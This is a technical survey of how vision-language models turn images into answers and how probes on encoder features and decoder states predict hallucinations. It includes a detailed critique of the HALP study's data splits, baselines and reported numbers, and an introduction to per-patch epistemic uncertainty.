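# Reading Uncertainty and Grounding Failures from the Visual Features of Vision-Language Models

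## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer, and where uncertainty can be read

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and produces a text reply. Most such models combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, with a large language model, which processes those numbers together with the text. The reply is usually fluent even when the image doesn't support it. For example, a model can describe a dog that isn't in the photograph as confidently as it describes the objects that are there.

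The usual way to catch a wrong answer is to check it after the model has finished writing. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups instead examined the vectors the model computes before it writes its first word. The earliest useful ones are the output of the vision encoder, which does not yet depend on the question. If a blurred or unfamiliar image changed this output in a detectable way, a system could ask for a better photograph or decline before generating an answer. How well image features alone predict a wrong answer has to be tested, although the architecture partly determines the result.

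### One image, one question

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was given a photograph of Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang, and asked where the complex is. The model answered Beijing. When the researchers asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, it replied that this was the Forbidden City.

*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 with a simple layout. Suppose it receives the same photograph and question. The software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. A 24-layer encoder from the CLIP family (networks trained to match pictures with their captions) then divides it into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that a vision transformer flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, maps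 the list to a vector, and then refines the vectors through self-attention, in which each position takes in information from the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of roof also reflects the rest of the roof.

These vectors are the encoder features. The notation here follows Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, who trained classifiers to predict hallucinations from a model's internal vectors. The encoder turns the image into $u_1, \dots, u_M$, one vector per patch, with $M = 576$ in this case. Many experiments need one vector for the whole image and take the mean:

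$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i$$

The mean is convenient and lossy. A plaque over the palace gate that fills three patches contributes about half a percent of it.

The projector, a small network, then maps each encoder feature $u_i$ into the space of the language model's word vectors, giving $v_i = P(u_i)$. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which used a single matrix for $P$. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced that matrix with a multilayer perceptron, a short stack of matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The projector processes each patch's feature separately and does not receive the question.

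The image and the question first come together in the language model. The question becomes a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector, and the model receives everything as one sequence. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order as a system prompt with general instructions, then the image tokens, then the question. LLaVA-1.5's language model has 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and $h_k^{(l)}$ stands for the vector, or hidden state, at position $k$ after layer $l$. From the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. "Beijing" first appears at this point, although the confusion behind it may have begun much earlier.

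### Three places to look

Researchers who want a warning before the first answer token have mostly read the model at three points.

| Reading point | What it is | Names in the papers | Can it depend on the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder features | $u_1, \dots, u_M$ or their mean, before the projector | VF in Kogilathota and colleagues | No |
| Image-token state | $h_k^{(l)}$ at an image position, usually the last | VT in Kogilathota and colleagues, VIS in Vo and colleagues | Not in a causal decoder with the image first |
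| Prompt-end state | $h_k^{(l)}$ at the last token of the prompt | QT in Kogilathota and colleagues, EOP in Vo and colleagues | Yes |

VIS is a state inside the language model, which Vo and colleagues collect from four of the model's middle and late layers. Its name can suggest the output of the vision encoder, and people may call both "visual features", but a result about VIS is not evidence about encoder features.

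The answer in the second row is "no", even though image-token states are computed inside the language model, which also receives the question. Language models of this kind generate text from left to right, so a causal mask lets position $i$ draw on position $j$ only when $j \le i$, and the question comes after the image. The vectors at the image positions start as the projected tokens, which don't depend on the question. Each layer updates them using only themselves and earlier positions, which hold the system prompt or image, so the question can't affect them at any layer. *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the image representations therefore stay the same however the question changes. The model computes identical states at all 576 image positions in all 32 layers whether the question is about the city or the colour of the roof.

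The rule that image-token states are independent of the question has exceptions, which depend on the attention mask and the order of the input. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a three-billion-parameter Google model with full attention over image and prompt, so its image tokens can attend to the prompt. Wang and colleagues changed the mask of ordinary models to let image tokens attend to the question and reported an average gain of 6.2% over 12 benchmarks, which suggests that keeping the question out hurts performance. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) makes a milder change. It lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions but not to later text, so their states remain independent of the question. Putting the question before the image removes that independence even if the mask is unchanged.

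Two consequences follow for everything that comes later.

First, a score computed from the encoder features alone cannot predict which questions about an image the model will get wrong, because the score is the same for every question. The palace photograph gets the same score for an easy question (is this a building?) and a hard one (what do the characters on the plaque say?). Over a whole dataset, such a score can still beat chance, since some images are hard for nearly every question. It can also beat chance because benchmarks tend to pair certain kinds of image with certain kinds of question, and a classifier can learn that pairing without learning anything about how well the model encoded the image.

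The second concerns comparisons between the first two reading points. In a plain LLaVA design, the image-token states depend only on the encoder features and a fixed system prompt, so they cannot hold more information about the image than the full set $u_1, \dots, u_M$. When a classifier does better on an image-token state than on $\bar{u}$, the language model may have made the information easier for the classifier to use, or the averaging may have discarded some of it.

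### Designs that move the boundary

LLaVA is the textbook case, and current models depart from it in ways that change what "the encoder features" are.

The number of vectors often shrinks before they reach the language model. In Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, the encoder turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that average pooling then reduces these to 256 before the projection. Each token the language model receives represents sixteen patches, so a score for one patch cannot be matched to a token that represents only that patch.

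The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two routes by which image features reach the language model in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. In the first, a merger compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token. The second, DeepStack, takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes each set through its own merger, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. Image information therefore keeps arriving after the language model has started processing, though none of it depends on the question. Reading only the encoder's last layer misses part of what the language model receives, and an image-token state in this model can contain information about the picture that the final encoder features lack.

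Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision gives its language model access to the image through cross-attention, instead of putting projected patches into the text sequence. In the cross-attention layers, the text positions supply the queries and the encoder features supply the keys and values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such layer after every fourth self-attention layer. It also reports 7,680 numbers per patch, since each feature vector joins the outputs of six encoder layers, including early ones. For the 11-billion-parameter version, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 40 by 40 patches for an image of 560 by 560 pixels. As in LLaVA, the encoder features do not depend on the question. The second reading point is harder to carry over, because this decoder has no run of image positions with one state per patch. An "image-token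 state" for Llama-3.2-Vision therefore needs its own definition, and I would not compare a figure reported under that name with one from LLaVA without checking what it refers to.

Some vision-language models have no separate vision encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this design from early systems such as Fuyu and EVE, which fed image patches straight into a decoder, to its own NEO models. The design has since reached a mainstream model family, Gemma 4. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the larger models have a 550-million-parameter vision encoder and the two smallest have a 150-million-parameter encoder, but the 12-billion-parameter model has none. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes the replacement as one matrix multiplication with a positional embedding and some normalisation, after which the language model takes over the visual processing.

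In a model without a visual encoder, "before fusion", taken literally, means a linear transform of raw pixels, which reveals little about whether the model has recognised the palace. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared matched models with and without an encoder to find where the visual processing happened. In the models without one, image representations moved away from their inputs much earlier in the decoder, so the shallow layers served as an implicit encoder. This change emerged during training, as the loss on image-and-text data fell slowly and then dropped sharply. Across that drop, attention to image tokens at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.217 to 0.645.

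For early warning, the boundary to keep is the point where the question enters the model. In the encoder-free models of Chen and colleagues, image tokens attend to each other in both directions and all other attention is causal, so the image-token states do not depend on a question that comes after the image. A researcher can read those states but has to choose a layer, because the design does not mark where visual processing ends.

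This may soon matter more than it does today. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that encoder-free models will match the others at around $10^{22}$ training operations, which is well within reach of large laboratories, but will need considerably more training to catch up on captioning and reading text in images. The gap in reading text is wide at small scale. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much the image raised a model's accuracy at reading digits from a document, and found a gain of 27.5 points with a frozen pretrained encoder and between 1.7 and 3.4 points without an encoder.

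### Ways of being wrong, and of being unsure

A hallucination is output that asserts something the image contradicts or does not contain. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinated objects (a cat reported on an empty kitchen counter), attributes (a green kettle described as red) and relations (a kettle said to be to the left of the stove when it is to the right).

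A grounding failure is an answer that the image does not support. It can happen because the encoder did not capture the relevant content, as when a street sign is too small to read after the image is resized, or because the features contain the content but the model does not use it in its answer. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example of the second kind using pictures of dotted surfaces tilted at various angles. When asked for the angle, the models kept to a few values, such as 0° and ±45°, even though the features in their vision modules correlated strongly with the true geometry.

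The two terms overlap but are not the same, because a grounding failure can produce a correct answer. A model asked the colour of a banana in a photograph too dark to show colour may correctly answer "yellow". That answer comes from the language prior, the model's expectation based on text statistics alone. The same prior gives a wrong answer when the bananas are visibly green.

Lucky answers like these spoil experiments because they count as visual successes even though the model didn't use the image. Vo and colleagues therefore repeat each question with a white canvas in place of the image, and drop the question if any of their four models still answers correctly. This filter and a second one, which removes yes/no and either/or questions, cut one set from 6,300 questions to 4,863 and another, on plants and animals, from 4,400 to 2,116.

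Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. If motion blur has smeared a number plate, no amount of training would recover the digits. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. For example, a model trained on few pictures of a rare moth may be unsure about a sharp, well-lit photograph that an entomologist could easily identify. The distinction can depend on the encoder. If a plate is legible in the original photograph but not at 336 by 336 pixels, the uncertainty is aleatoric for an encoder limited to that size, but an encoder with a higher input resolution could remove it.

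The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better photograph helps with the plate and does nothing for the moth.

### Probes, and how to score them

Most of the evidence on early signals comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the internal vectors of a frozen model. The procedure is simple. Run the model on some thousands of images and questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the vector from the chosen reading point. Then train the probe on part of the data to predict the mark from the vector, and test it on the rest. The simplest version is linear,

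$$s = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{u} + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. Kogilathota and colleagues use something larger, a perceptron with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. A successful probe establishes that the information is there to extract. It leaves open whether the model itself uses it, which takes further controls to find out.

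The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. The example below uses six answers with invented scores.

| Answer | Outcome | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | correct | 0.6 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 |
| D | correct | 0.3 |
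| E | correct | 0.2 |
| F | correct | 0.1 |

Two wrong and four correct answers make eight pairs. A scores higher than all four correct answers, while C scores higher than D, E and F but lower than B. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores would average 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A tie counts as half a pair. This limits the AUROC of encoder features, because two questions about the same image always tie when one is answered correctly and the other wrongly.

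AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, which can mislead anyone who has to act on the warnings. Suppose there were ten answers like each of B, D, E and F, but still only one A and one C. The score would order 70 of the 80 pairs correctly, so the AUROC would again be 0.875. But catching both errors would mean flagging all twelve answers scoring 0.4 or higher, ten of which are correct.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects the difference. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that get flagged. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list and average the precision at each error. In the table, the precision is 1/1 at A and 2/3 at C, for an average of 0.83. In the enlarged set, those values are 1/1 and 2/12, for an average of 0.58. Vo and colleagues report PR-AUC because their classes are unbalanced.

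A random score gets a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, which is 0.33 in the table and 0.05 in the enlarged set. A PR-AUC of 0.6 for detecting errors is therefore far above chance when one answer in twenty is wrong, but no better than chance when three in five are. The chance level also depends on whether the researchers counted errors or correct answers as the positive class, so a PR-AUC cannot be interpreted without the base rate.

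Both measures depend only on the ranking. Calibration is a separate property. If the scores are calibrated, about 30% of the answers with a stated risk of 30% turn out wrong. Halving every score in the table changes the stated risks but leaves the AUROC at 0.875. Giving all six answers a risk of one in three would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the six are wrong, but the AUROC would be 0.5.

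Huang and colleagues note that vision-language models' output probabilities are overconfident and poorly calibrated, particularly after fine-tuning on human feedback. A probe is not automatically better calibrated. A high AUROC is enough to justify sending the riskiest tenth of answers to a person for review, but telling a user that an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong requires checking the probe's predicted risks against actual error rates on data it was not trained on.

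## Predicting hallucination from encoder features alone: the HALP experiment

In *HALP*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in Rabat in March 2026, Kogilathota and colleagues tested directly whether encoder features can predict a wrong answer. They trained the same kind of probe at all three reading points in eight open models. Encoder features gave an average AUROC of 0.694, against 0.873 for prompt-end states. The image alone therefore gives some warning of a wrong answer, but it is much less certain that the warning reflects what the encoder failed to capture, because the experiment does not rule out simpler explanations.

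### Data, labels and probes

The data are 10,000 image-question pairs from six existing benchmarks. The largest share, 3,926 pairs, comes from *AMBER* (2023), which builds its questions from fixed templates, such as asking whether two named objects are in direct contact. Another 2,784 come from *HaloQuest* (2024), which mixes real and synthetic images and includes questions with false premises. POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a photograph, supplies 1,230. The rest come from MME (885), a broad test that includes celebrities and landmarks; HallusionBench (617), a collection of visual illusions and similar traps; and MathVista (558), which tests mathematical reasoning about images. About two-thirds of the questions are yes-or-no questions.

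Each model answered every question. GPT-4 then compared the answer with the benchmark's reference answer, without looking at the image, and marked it 1 for a hallucination or 0 otherwise. Under lenient instructions, GPT-4 was to mark a 1 only if the answer invented something, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong, and to accept paraphrases and correct extra detail. An arithmetic mistake on a MathVista chart also counts as a hallucination under this rule, so the label roughly means "wrong answer". It doesn't separate errors in perception from gaps in knowledge, a distinction Vo and colleagues later tried to make.

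Three people labelled 200 of the answers to check the GPT-4 judge, whose labels matched their consensus on 97%. That is good agreement, but only about one answer in ten in this dataset is a hallucination. If the 3% disagreement held throughout, each model would have around 300 wrong labels, compared with roughly 1,000 hallucinations. Kogilathota and colleagues don't report which way the disagreements went. Random labelling mistakes pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they would make the probes look worse than they are.

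The probe for encoder features received the mean vector $\bar{u}$. For each of the two kinds of decoder state, the researchers trained a separate probe at each of five depths, from the first layer to the last. All the probes had the three hidden layers described earlier. The researchers trained them for 50 passes over 80% of the data (about 8,000 pairs) and measured AUROC on the remaining 20% (about 2,000 pairs), which served as the validation set. They used one random split, stratified by question type.

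### Results in eight models

The table gives the AUROC at each reading point, using the last decoder layer for the second and third. The final column is the approximate share of answers that GPT-4 marked as hallucinations. It combines the rates that Kogilathota and colleagues report for four question types with the number of questions in each.

| Model | Encoder features | Image-token state | Prompt-end state | Hallucinations |
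|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 10% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 | 10% |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 | 9% |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 12% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 | 11% |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 | 10% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 14% |
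| Mean | 0.694 | 0.685 | 0.873 | 10% |

The last model is probably not LLaVA-Next. It appears as LLaVA-1.5-8B in the set-up description, which links to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and an appendix lists the same numbers under LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Encoder features predict hallucination better than chance in all eight models. On average they do about as well as image-token states, doing better in four models and worse in four. Prompt-end states do better than encoder features in seven of the eight, by 0.13 to 0.29.

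In the table, encoder features don't give the best result for any of the eight models. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest encoder result, but its prompt-end state reaches 0.915. These results don't support the claim in Kogilathota and colleagues' abstract that visual or mid-layer features "dominate in a few architectures", for which they give Qwen2.5-VL, at about 0.79, as the example.

Some of the differences between models may also be due to chance. On a validation set of 2,000 examples with about 200 hallucinations, an AUROC near 0.69 is uncertain by roughly ±0.04, by the usual formula and assuming independent questions. The gap between Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but the order of the four models between 0.67 and 0.73 could easily change with another split.

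FastVLM is the exception. Its prompt-end state scores 0.672 at the first layer but only 0.614 at the last, and its highest score, 0.709, comes from the image-token state halfway through the decoder. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that FastVLM may integrate image and text only weakly, or fuse them at an earlier stage. Early fusion can't explain the 0.709, because the image comes before the question and the decoder uses a causal mask, so the image-token state doesn't depend on the question. Weak integration is also hard to reconcile with FastVLM answering about 91% of the questions acceptably.

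The vector may instead have come from the wrong position. Some LLaVA-style code keeps one placeholder for the image in the list of tokens and expands it into many vectors inside the model. A position counted on the original list would then fall among the image tokens instead of at the end of the prompt. The probe would perform about as well as one on image tokens, which roughly matches FastVLM's results. This is a guess, but it is easy to check by applying the model's output layer to the final-layer vector. If this doesn't reproduce the model's probabilities for the first word of the answer, the vector is not the prompt-end state.

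### One score for every question about an image

A probe on encoder features alone gives every question about an image the same score, so at best it can rank images by how often the model answers questions about them incorrectly. Its highest possible AUROC is therefore usually below 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about each of 100 images. It gets half the questions wrong on 20 hard images and 5% wrong on the other 80. That makes 100 errors and 100 correct answers on the hard images, and 40 errors and 760 correct answers on the easy ones. The best score that ignores the question gives every hard image the same value and every easy image the same lower value.

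There are 140 × 860 = 120,400 pairs of an error and a correct answer. In 76,000 of them the error is on a hard image and the correct answer on an easy one, so the order is right. In another 40,400 both are on images of the same kind and tie, which counts for half. The AUROC is

$$\frac{76{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 40{,}400}{120{,}400} \approx 0.80.$$

For any score with just two values, the same result comes from a shorter formula,

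$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + e - c\right),$$

where $e$ is the share of errors that get the higher score and $c$ is the share of correct answers that get it. Here $e$ is 100/140 and $c$ is 100/860.

In this example, 0.80 would be the best result possible for a probe that sees only the image. This ceiling depends on the data. It would be 0.5 if the model were equally likely to fail on every image, regardless of what the encoder features contained, and 1 if the model got either all or none of the questions about each image right.

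Hallucination benchmarks tend to lower the ceiling on an image-only score because they deliberately ask easy and hard questions about the same picture. *RePOPE* (2025) reports that POPE asks six questions about each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In its adversarial variant, the absent objects are those that most often appear alongside the ones in the picture. A model that says yes too readily will answer the first three questions correctly and may get the other three wrong. An image-only score is the same for all six, so it can't separate the errors from the correct answers. AMBER asks more questions per picture. *Image Tokens Matter* (2025) counts 14,216 yes/no questions on 1,004 images, or about fourteen per image.

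The published figures don't show how close 0.694 is to the ceiling in HALP's data, because Kogilathota and colleagues give no error rates for individual images. Their data would allow an estimate. For every image with several questions, one could leave out one question and use the model's error rate on the others as the risk score for the question left out. This score uses no features. With only three or four other questions, the estimate would be rough and probably too low. A probe at 0.69 would look impressive if the estimate were 0.72, but poor if it were 0.90.

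Prompt-end states aren't subject to this ceiling, so part of their advantage has nothing to do with visual information.

### What the probe may have learned instead

The probe may also have beaten chance by recognising which benchmark an image came from. The six benchmarks contain visibly different images. AMBER and POPE consist of ordinary photographs, HaloQuest includes synthetic images, and MathVista has many charts and geometric diagrams.

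A difference in error rates between benchmarks is then enough to predict errors. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about photographs with a 5% error rate and 1,000 about diagrams with a 25% error rate. A score that is high for diagrams and low for photographs puts 250 of the 300 errors in the high group, along with 750 of the 1,700 correct answers. By the formula above, its AUROC is 0.696, almost exactly the average HALP reports for encoder features. Yet every question within a benchmark gets the same score, so the score can't be used to detect a problem with a particular image, such as a photograph that is too dark.

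HALP reports hallucination rates for eight subject areas, averaged over the models, but not for each benchmark. The models hallucinated on 46.9% of the questions about video and the order of events, 21.2% of those about knowledge and identity, and 7.1% of those about attributes such as colour or wetness. Using only these area averages as risk scores, weighted by the number of questions in each area, gives an AUROC of about 0.64. Two of the eight encoder probes, those for LLaVA and Phi-4, score lower.

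The comparison is rough, because a probe can't always infer a question's area from the picture, and an individual model's rates may vary more or less than the average. But a label with eight values gives a baseline of 0.64, and 0.694 is much closer to that than to the chance level of 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL's score of 0.787 is harder to explain this way.

Similar baselines have nearly matched other detectors. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use a model's internal signals to find invented objects in captions. They compared these methods with a rule that scores each object only by how late it appears in the caption. Over six models, the rule averaged an AUROC of 0.805, and the best internal method averaged 0.813. When they removed the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the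 start, several of the internal scores fell, which suggests that they too largely measured position. HALP's probes work before any caption exists, so they can't use this shortcut. The obvious equivalent for HALP is a baseline that uses only the name of the benchmark.

Pooling can reverse a trend as well as inflate a result. *HaloProbe* reports a case of Simpson's paradox in captioning, where differences in word position and repetition caused the trend linking attention to hallucination to reverse when the data were aggregated. Reporting the AUROC for each benchmark alongside the pooled value would show whether anything similar affects HALP. A stricter test would train the probe on five benchmarks and evaluate it on the sixth. That would also be closer to how such a probe would be used, since users' photographs don't come from benchmarks with known error rates.

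### The same images on both sides of the split

Kogilathota and colleagues split the data by question and stratified it by question type. They don't describe any step to keep all questions about one image on the same side of the split, and given the benchmarks' sizes, many images must have appeared on both sides. The 3,926 AMBER pairs come from at most 1,004 images, an average of at least 3.9 pairs per image. The 1,230 POPE pairs come from at most 500 images, if the common version of that benchmark was used.

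If an image has four questions and one lands in the validation set, a random 80/20 split puts at least one of the other three in the training set 99.2% of the time ($1 - 0.2^3$). AMBER and POPE make up just over half the dataset, so for about half the validation questions, the encoder probe had nearly always trained on the same vector, paired with another question's label.

The probe is large enough to exploit this. It has 163,840 weights between its hidden layers alone, and it trains for 50 passes over 8,000 examples. It could memorise that the model had trouble with one street scene and not with another. Using past results to predict further errors on that street scene is legitimate, but success there is little evidence that the probe would work on untested photographs, which are the ones an early warning is needed for.

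How much this adds to the reported AUROC is unknown. If the other questions about an image reveal little about its difficulty, the probe may even have learned noise from them and done worse. Splitting the data by image instead of by question and retraining the probes would fix the problem. Training all the probes in the study took only about ten hours on one consumer graphics card, including the time to run the eight models.

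Choosing layers on the reported data is a smaller concern. The main comparison uses the last layer for every model, and encoder features are read at only one point, so neither was selected by its score. The abstract's "up to 0.93" is more affected, because two of the three results behind it, Phi-4 at three-quarters depth and Molmo at half depth, are the best of five depths on the same validation data. Their last-layer values are 0.903 and 0.919.

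The researchers also tried nine thresholds for flagging an answer and kept the one that best balanced precision and recall on the held-out data. For Qwen2.5-VL's encoder features, that threshold caught 38% of the hallucinations, and 19% of the flagged answers were hallucinations. Both figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same held-out data.

### How much the question predicts by itself

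Probes on prompt-end states can also get their higher AUROC from a shortcut, because the question itself helps predict whether the model will hallucinate. If a model is bad at identifying celebrities, it is likely to answer "Who is this?" incorrectly whatever the photograph looks like. A probe can also use the question format, since HALP mixes yes/no and open-ended questions, and a guess is right far more often when there are only two possible answers.

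Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured this effect in text-only models. They gave the question to a separate sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Without any information from Llama's internals, the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. On the dataset where the classifier did best, a probe on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.888, but this fell to 0.703 when the training and test questions came from different subject areas. *PARALLAX* (2026) points to another such artefact in HaluEval, a text benchmark that puts correct and hallucinated answers into the same prompt, so a detector can rely on wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

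Kogilathota and colleagues don't report a question-only baseline, but their appendix contains a result very close to one. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the first cross-attention layer comes after several ordinary layers, so at the shallowest depth they probed, the prompt-end state can't contain any information about the image. The probe on that state still reaches an AUROC of 0.862. They call this depth layer 1 in one place and layer 0 in another, but the argument holds for both.

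With the image available, a probe on the same model scores 0.896 at the last layer and 0.926 at the best layer. A probe that has only the text of the question achieves most of this performance, and does much better than the encoder probe, which has only the image and scores 0.770.

At this depth, Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 have values of 0.861 and 0.863. These are harder to interpret because the models' text positions can attend to the image from the first layer on. LLaVA and SmolVLM2 start at 0.50, as one would expect if the vector were the embedding of a fixed token that ends every prompt. By a quarter of the way through the decoder, they have reached 0.845 and 0.897.

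Kogilathota and colleagues attribute the better prediction from prompt-end states to multimodal reasoning, and conclude that the best time to intervene is after that reasoning and before generation. But in the one model whose architecture separates the two sources cleanly, the question alone accounts for most of the result. A more useful test would measure how much the prompt-end state and the encoder features each add to a question-only classifier. For the encoder features, this could be done with a probe that combined $\bar{u}$ with an embedding of the question. Such a probe might come close to 0.9 without reading any state of the language model, in which case a system could predict hallucination nearly as well before the language model started.

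### Discrepancies in the published numbers

HALP's text reports average AUROCs of 0.696 for encoder features, 0.709 for image-token states and 0.890 for prompt-end states, but its main results average 0.694, 0.685 and 0.873. Taking each model's best layer doesn't explain the difference, because that would give 0.701 and 0.894 for the two kinds of decoder state, and encoder features have no layers to choose from. The averages in the table above follow from the individual values, so they are the ones to use.

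The table of hallucination rates lists 3,493 attribute questions and 1,622 object questions, but another table lists the reverse. FastVLM's 7.58% hallucination rate on attribute questions matches 123 out of 1,622, and no whole number out of 3,493 gives that percentage. Nearly all the other rates also fit the other table's counts, so the rates table has the two counts swapped, though the rates seem to be correct. The appendix also lists 1,072 questions on scenes, actions and complex visual challenges under objects, but the totals add up only if those questions belong to "Other".

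A third slip, in labelling, affects the result for encoder features. Kogilathota and colleagues compare prompt-end states with a weaker signal for each type of question, and report the largest gap, 0.237, for attribute questions. The weaker signal is the image-token state according to the column heading, but visual features according to the caption. We can't tell which is correct without the underlying data, so we can't use this breakdown to determine what kind of error encoder features predict best.

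This suggests some caution about the finer claims, particularly because the study used only one split and one seed, but it does not alter the main results for the eight models.

### Why the models differ

Kogilathota and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the differences between models, one of which concerns depth. In several models, the prompt-end state predicts hallucination best in the middle or three-quarters of the way through the decoder, and slightly less well at the end. They propose that the middle layers hold a richer representation of image and text, and that later layers specialise in choosing the next token and lose some of the signs of uncertainty.

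The drops are small. Llama-3.2-Vision goes from 0.926 to 0.896 and LLaVA from 0.905 to 0.903, while Gemma-3 keeps improving up to the last layer. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and image-based splits would show whether the declines are real. If they are, training the probe on more examples could help identify the cause. The gap should shrink if the last layers have only made the signal harder to extract, and stay if they have discarded it.

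The other hypothesis, from Kogilathota and colleagues, is that models differ in where signs of a perceptual failure appear. In "vision-centric" models, the encoder features already contain strong signs of the failure, while in "fusion-centric" models the signs appear only once image and text are combined. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision would be vision-centric, and LLaVA and Phi-4 would be fusion-centric.

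Phi-4's encoder features score only 0.617, but its image-token state already scores 0.769 at the shallowest depth and 0.786 in the middle. If Phi-4 has the layout Kogilathota and colleagues describe, that state doesn't depend on the question, so fusion with the text can't explain the improvement. In that case, averaging the encoder features must have lost the information or left it in a form the probe couldn't use.

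The models' results may also differ because the models make different kinds of mistakes. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and Phi-4, about half of the hallucinations fall under "Other", which includes calculation, reading text, identities and video. Many of those questions come with distinctive pictures. These three models also score highest, between 0.77 and 0.79, when the probe uses only features that should be independent of the question. In LLaVA, which scores lowest on such features, only a third of the hallucinations are in that category. FastVLM is an exception, with close to half of its hallucinations under "Other" but a score of only 0.71, and eight models is a small sample. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the probes mostly learned which kinds of picture go with hallucination.

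An experiment could distinguish between these explanations, because all eight models answered the same questions about the same images. One probe would predict LLaVA's errors from Qwen2.5-VL's encoder features, and another would predict Qwen2.5-VL's errors from LLaVA's features. If both encoders' features predict Qwen2.5-VL's errors well, those errors depend more on the kind of picture. If Qwen2.5-VL's features predict both models' errors well, its mean vector is the more informative description of an image. The results would support the idea of a vision-centric model only if an encoder's features predict its own model's errors better than other models' errors, on images not used to train the probe and within a single benchmark.

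## Uncertain image patches inside the vision encoder

Kogilathota and colleagues probed the mean of all the patch vectors, so their probes could not show which part of an image the encoder had trouble with. A score for each patch could show this, and a system could then ask for a closer photograph of one street sign instead of rejecting the whole picture. Seo, Kang and colleagues at Seoul National University computed such scores inside the vision encoder in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* (2025). They argue that patches with high epistemic uncertainty are a key factor in why models describe objects that are not in the image. Their evidence is a correlation between uncertainty and these errors, and an intervention that masks the uncertain patches. The correlation is probably real, but it is less clear what the score measures and whether the masked patches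 caused the errors.

### Measuring the uncertainty of one patch

One could estimate epistemic uncertainty by training many networks on the same data and seeing where they disagree, which is very expensive. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper imitation. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the image through the rest, and repeats this with a new selection each time. Seo and colleagues used 1,000 passes. If $z_i^{(t)}$ is the vector for patch $i$ in pass $t$, and $\bar{z}_i$ is its mean over all $T$ passes, the variance is

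$$U_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert z_i^{(t)} - \bar{z}_i\right\rVert^2.$$

A patch gets a high score if its vector changes a lot from pass to pass.

To relate these scores to hallucination, the researchers used CHAIR, which compares the objects in a model's description with those annotated in the picture. CHAIR$_S$ is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR$_I$ is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. The researchers took the patches in the upper tail of uncertainty (the "top 1-sigma") and grouped them by variance. Both CHAIR scores rose with variance, while F1, which also penalises leaving out real objects, fell. All three trends were statistically significant (Spearman's rank correlation, p < 0.05).

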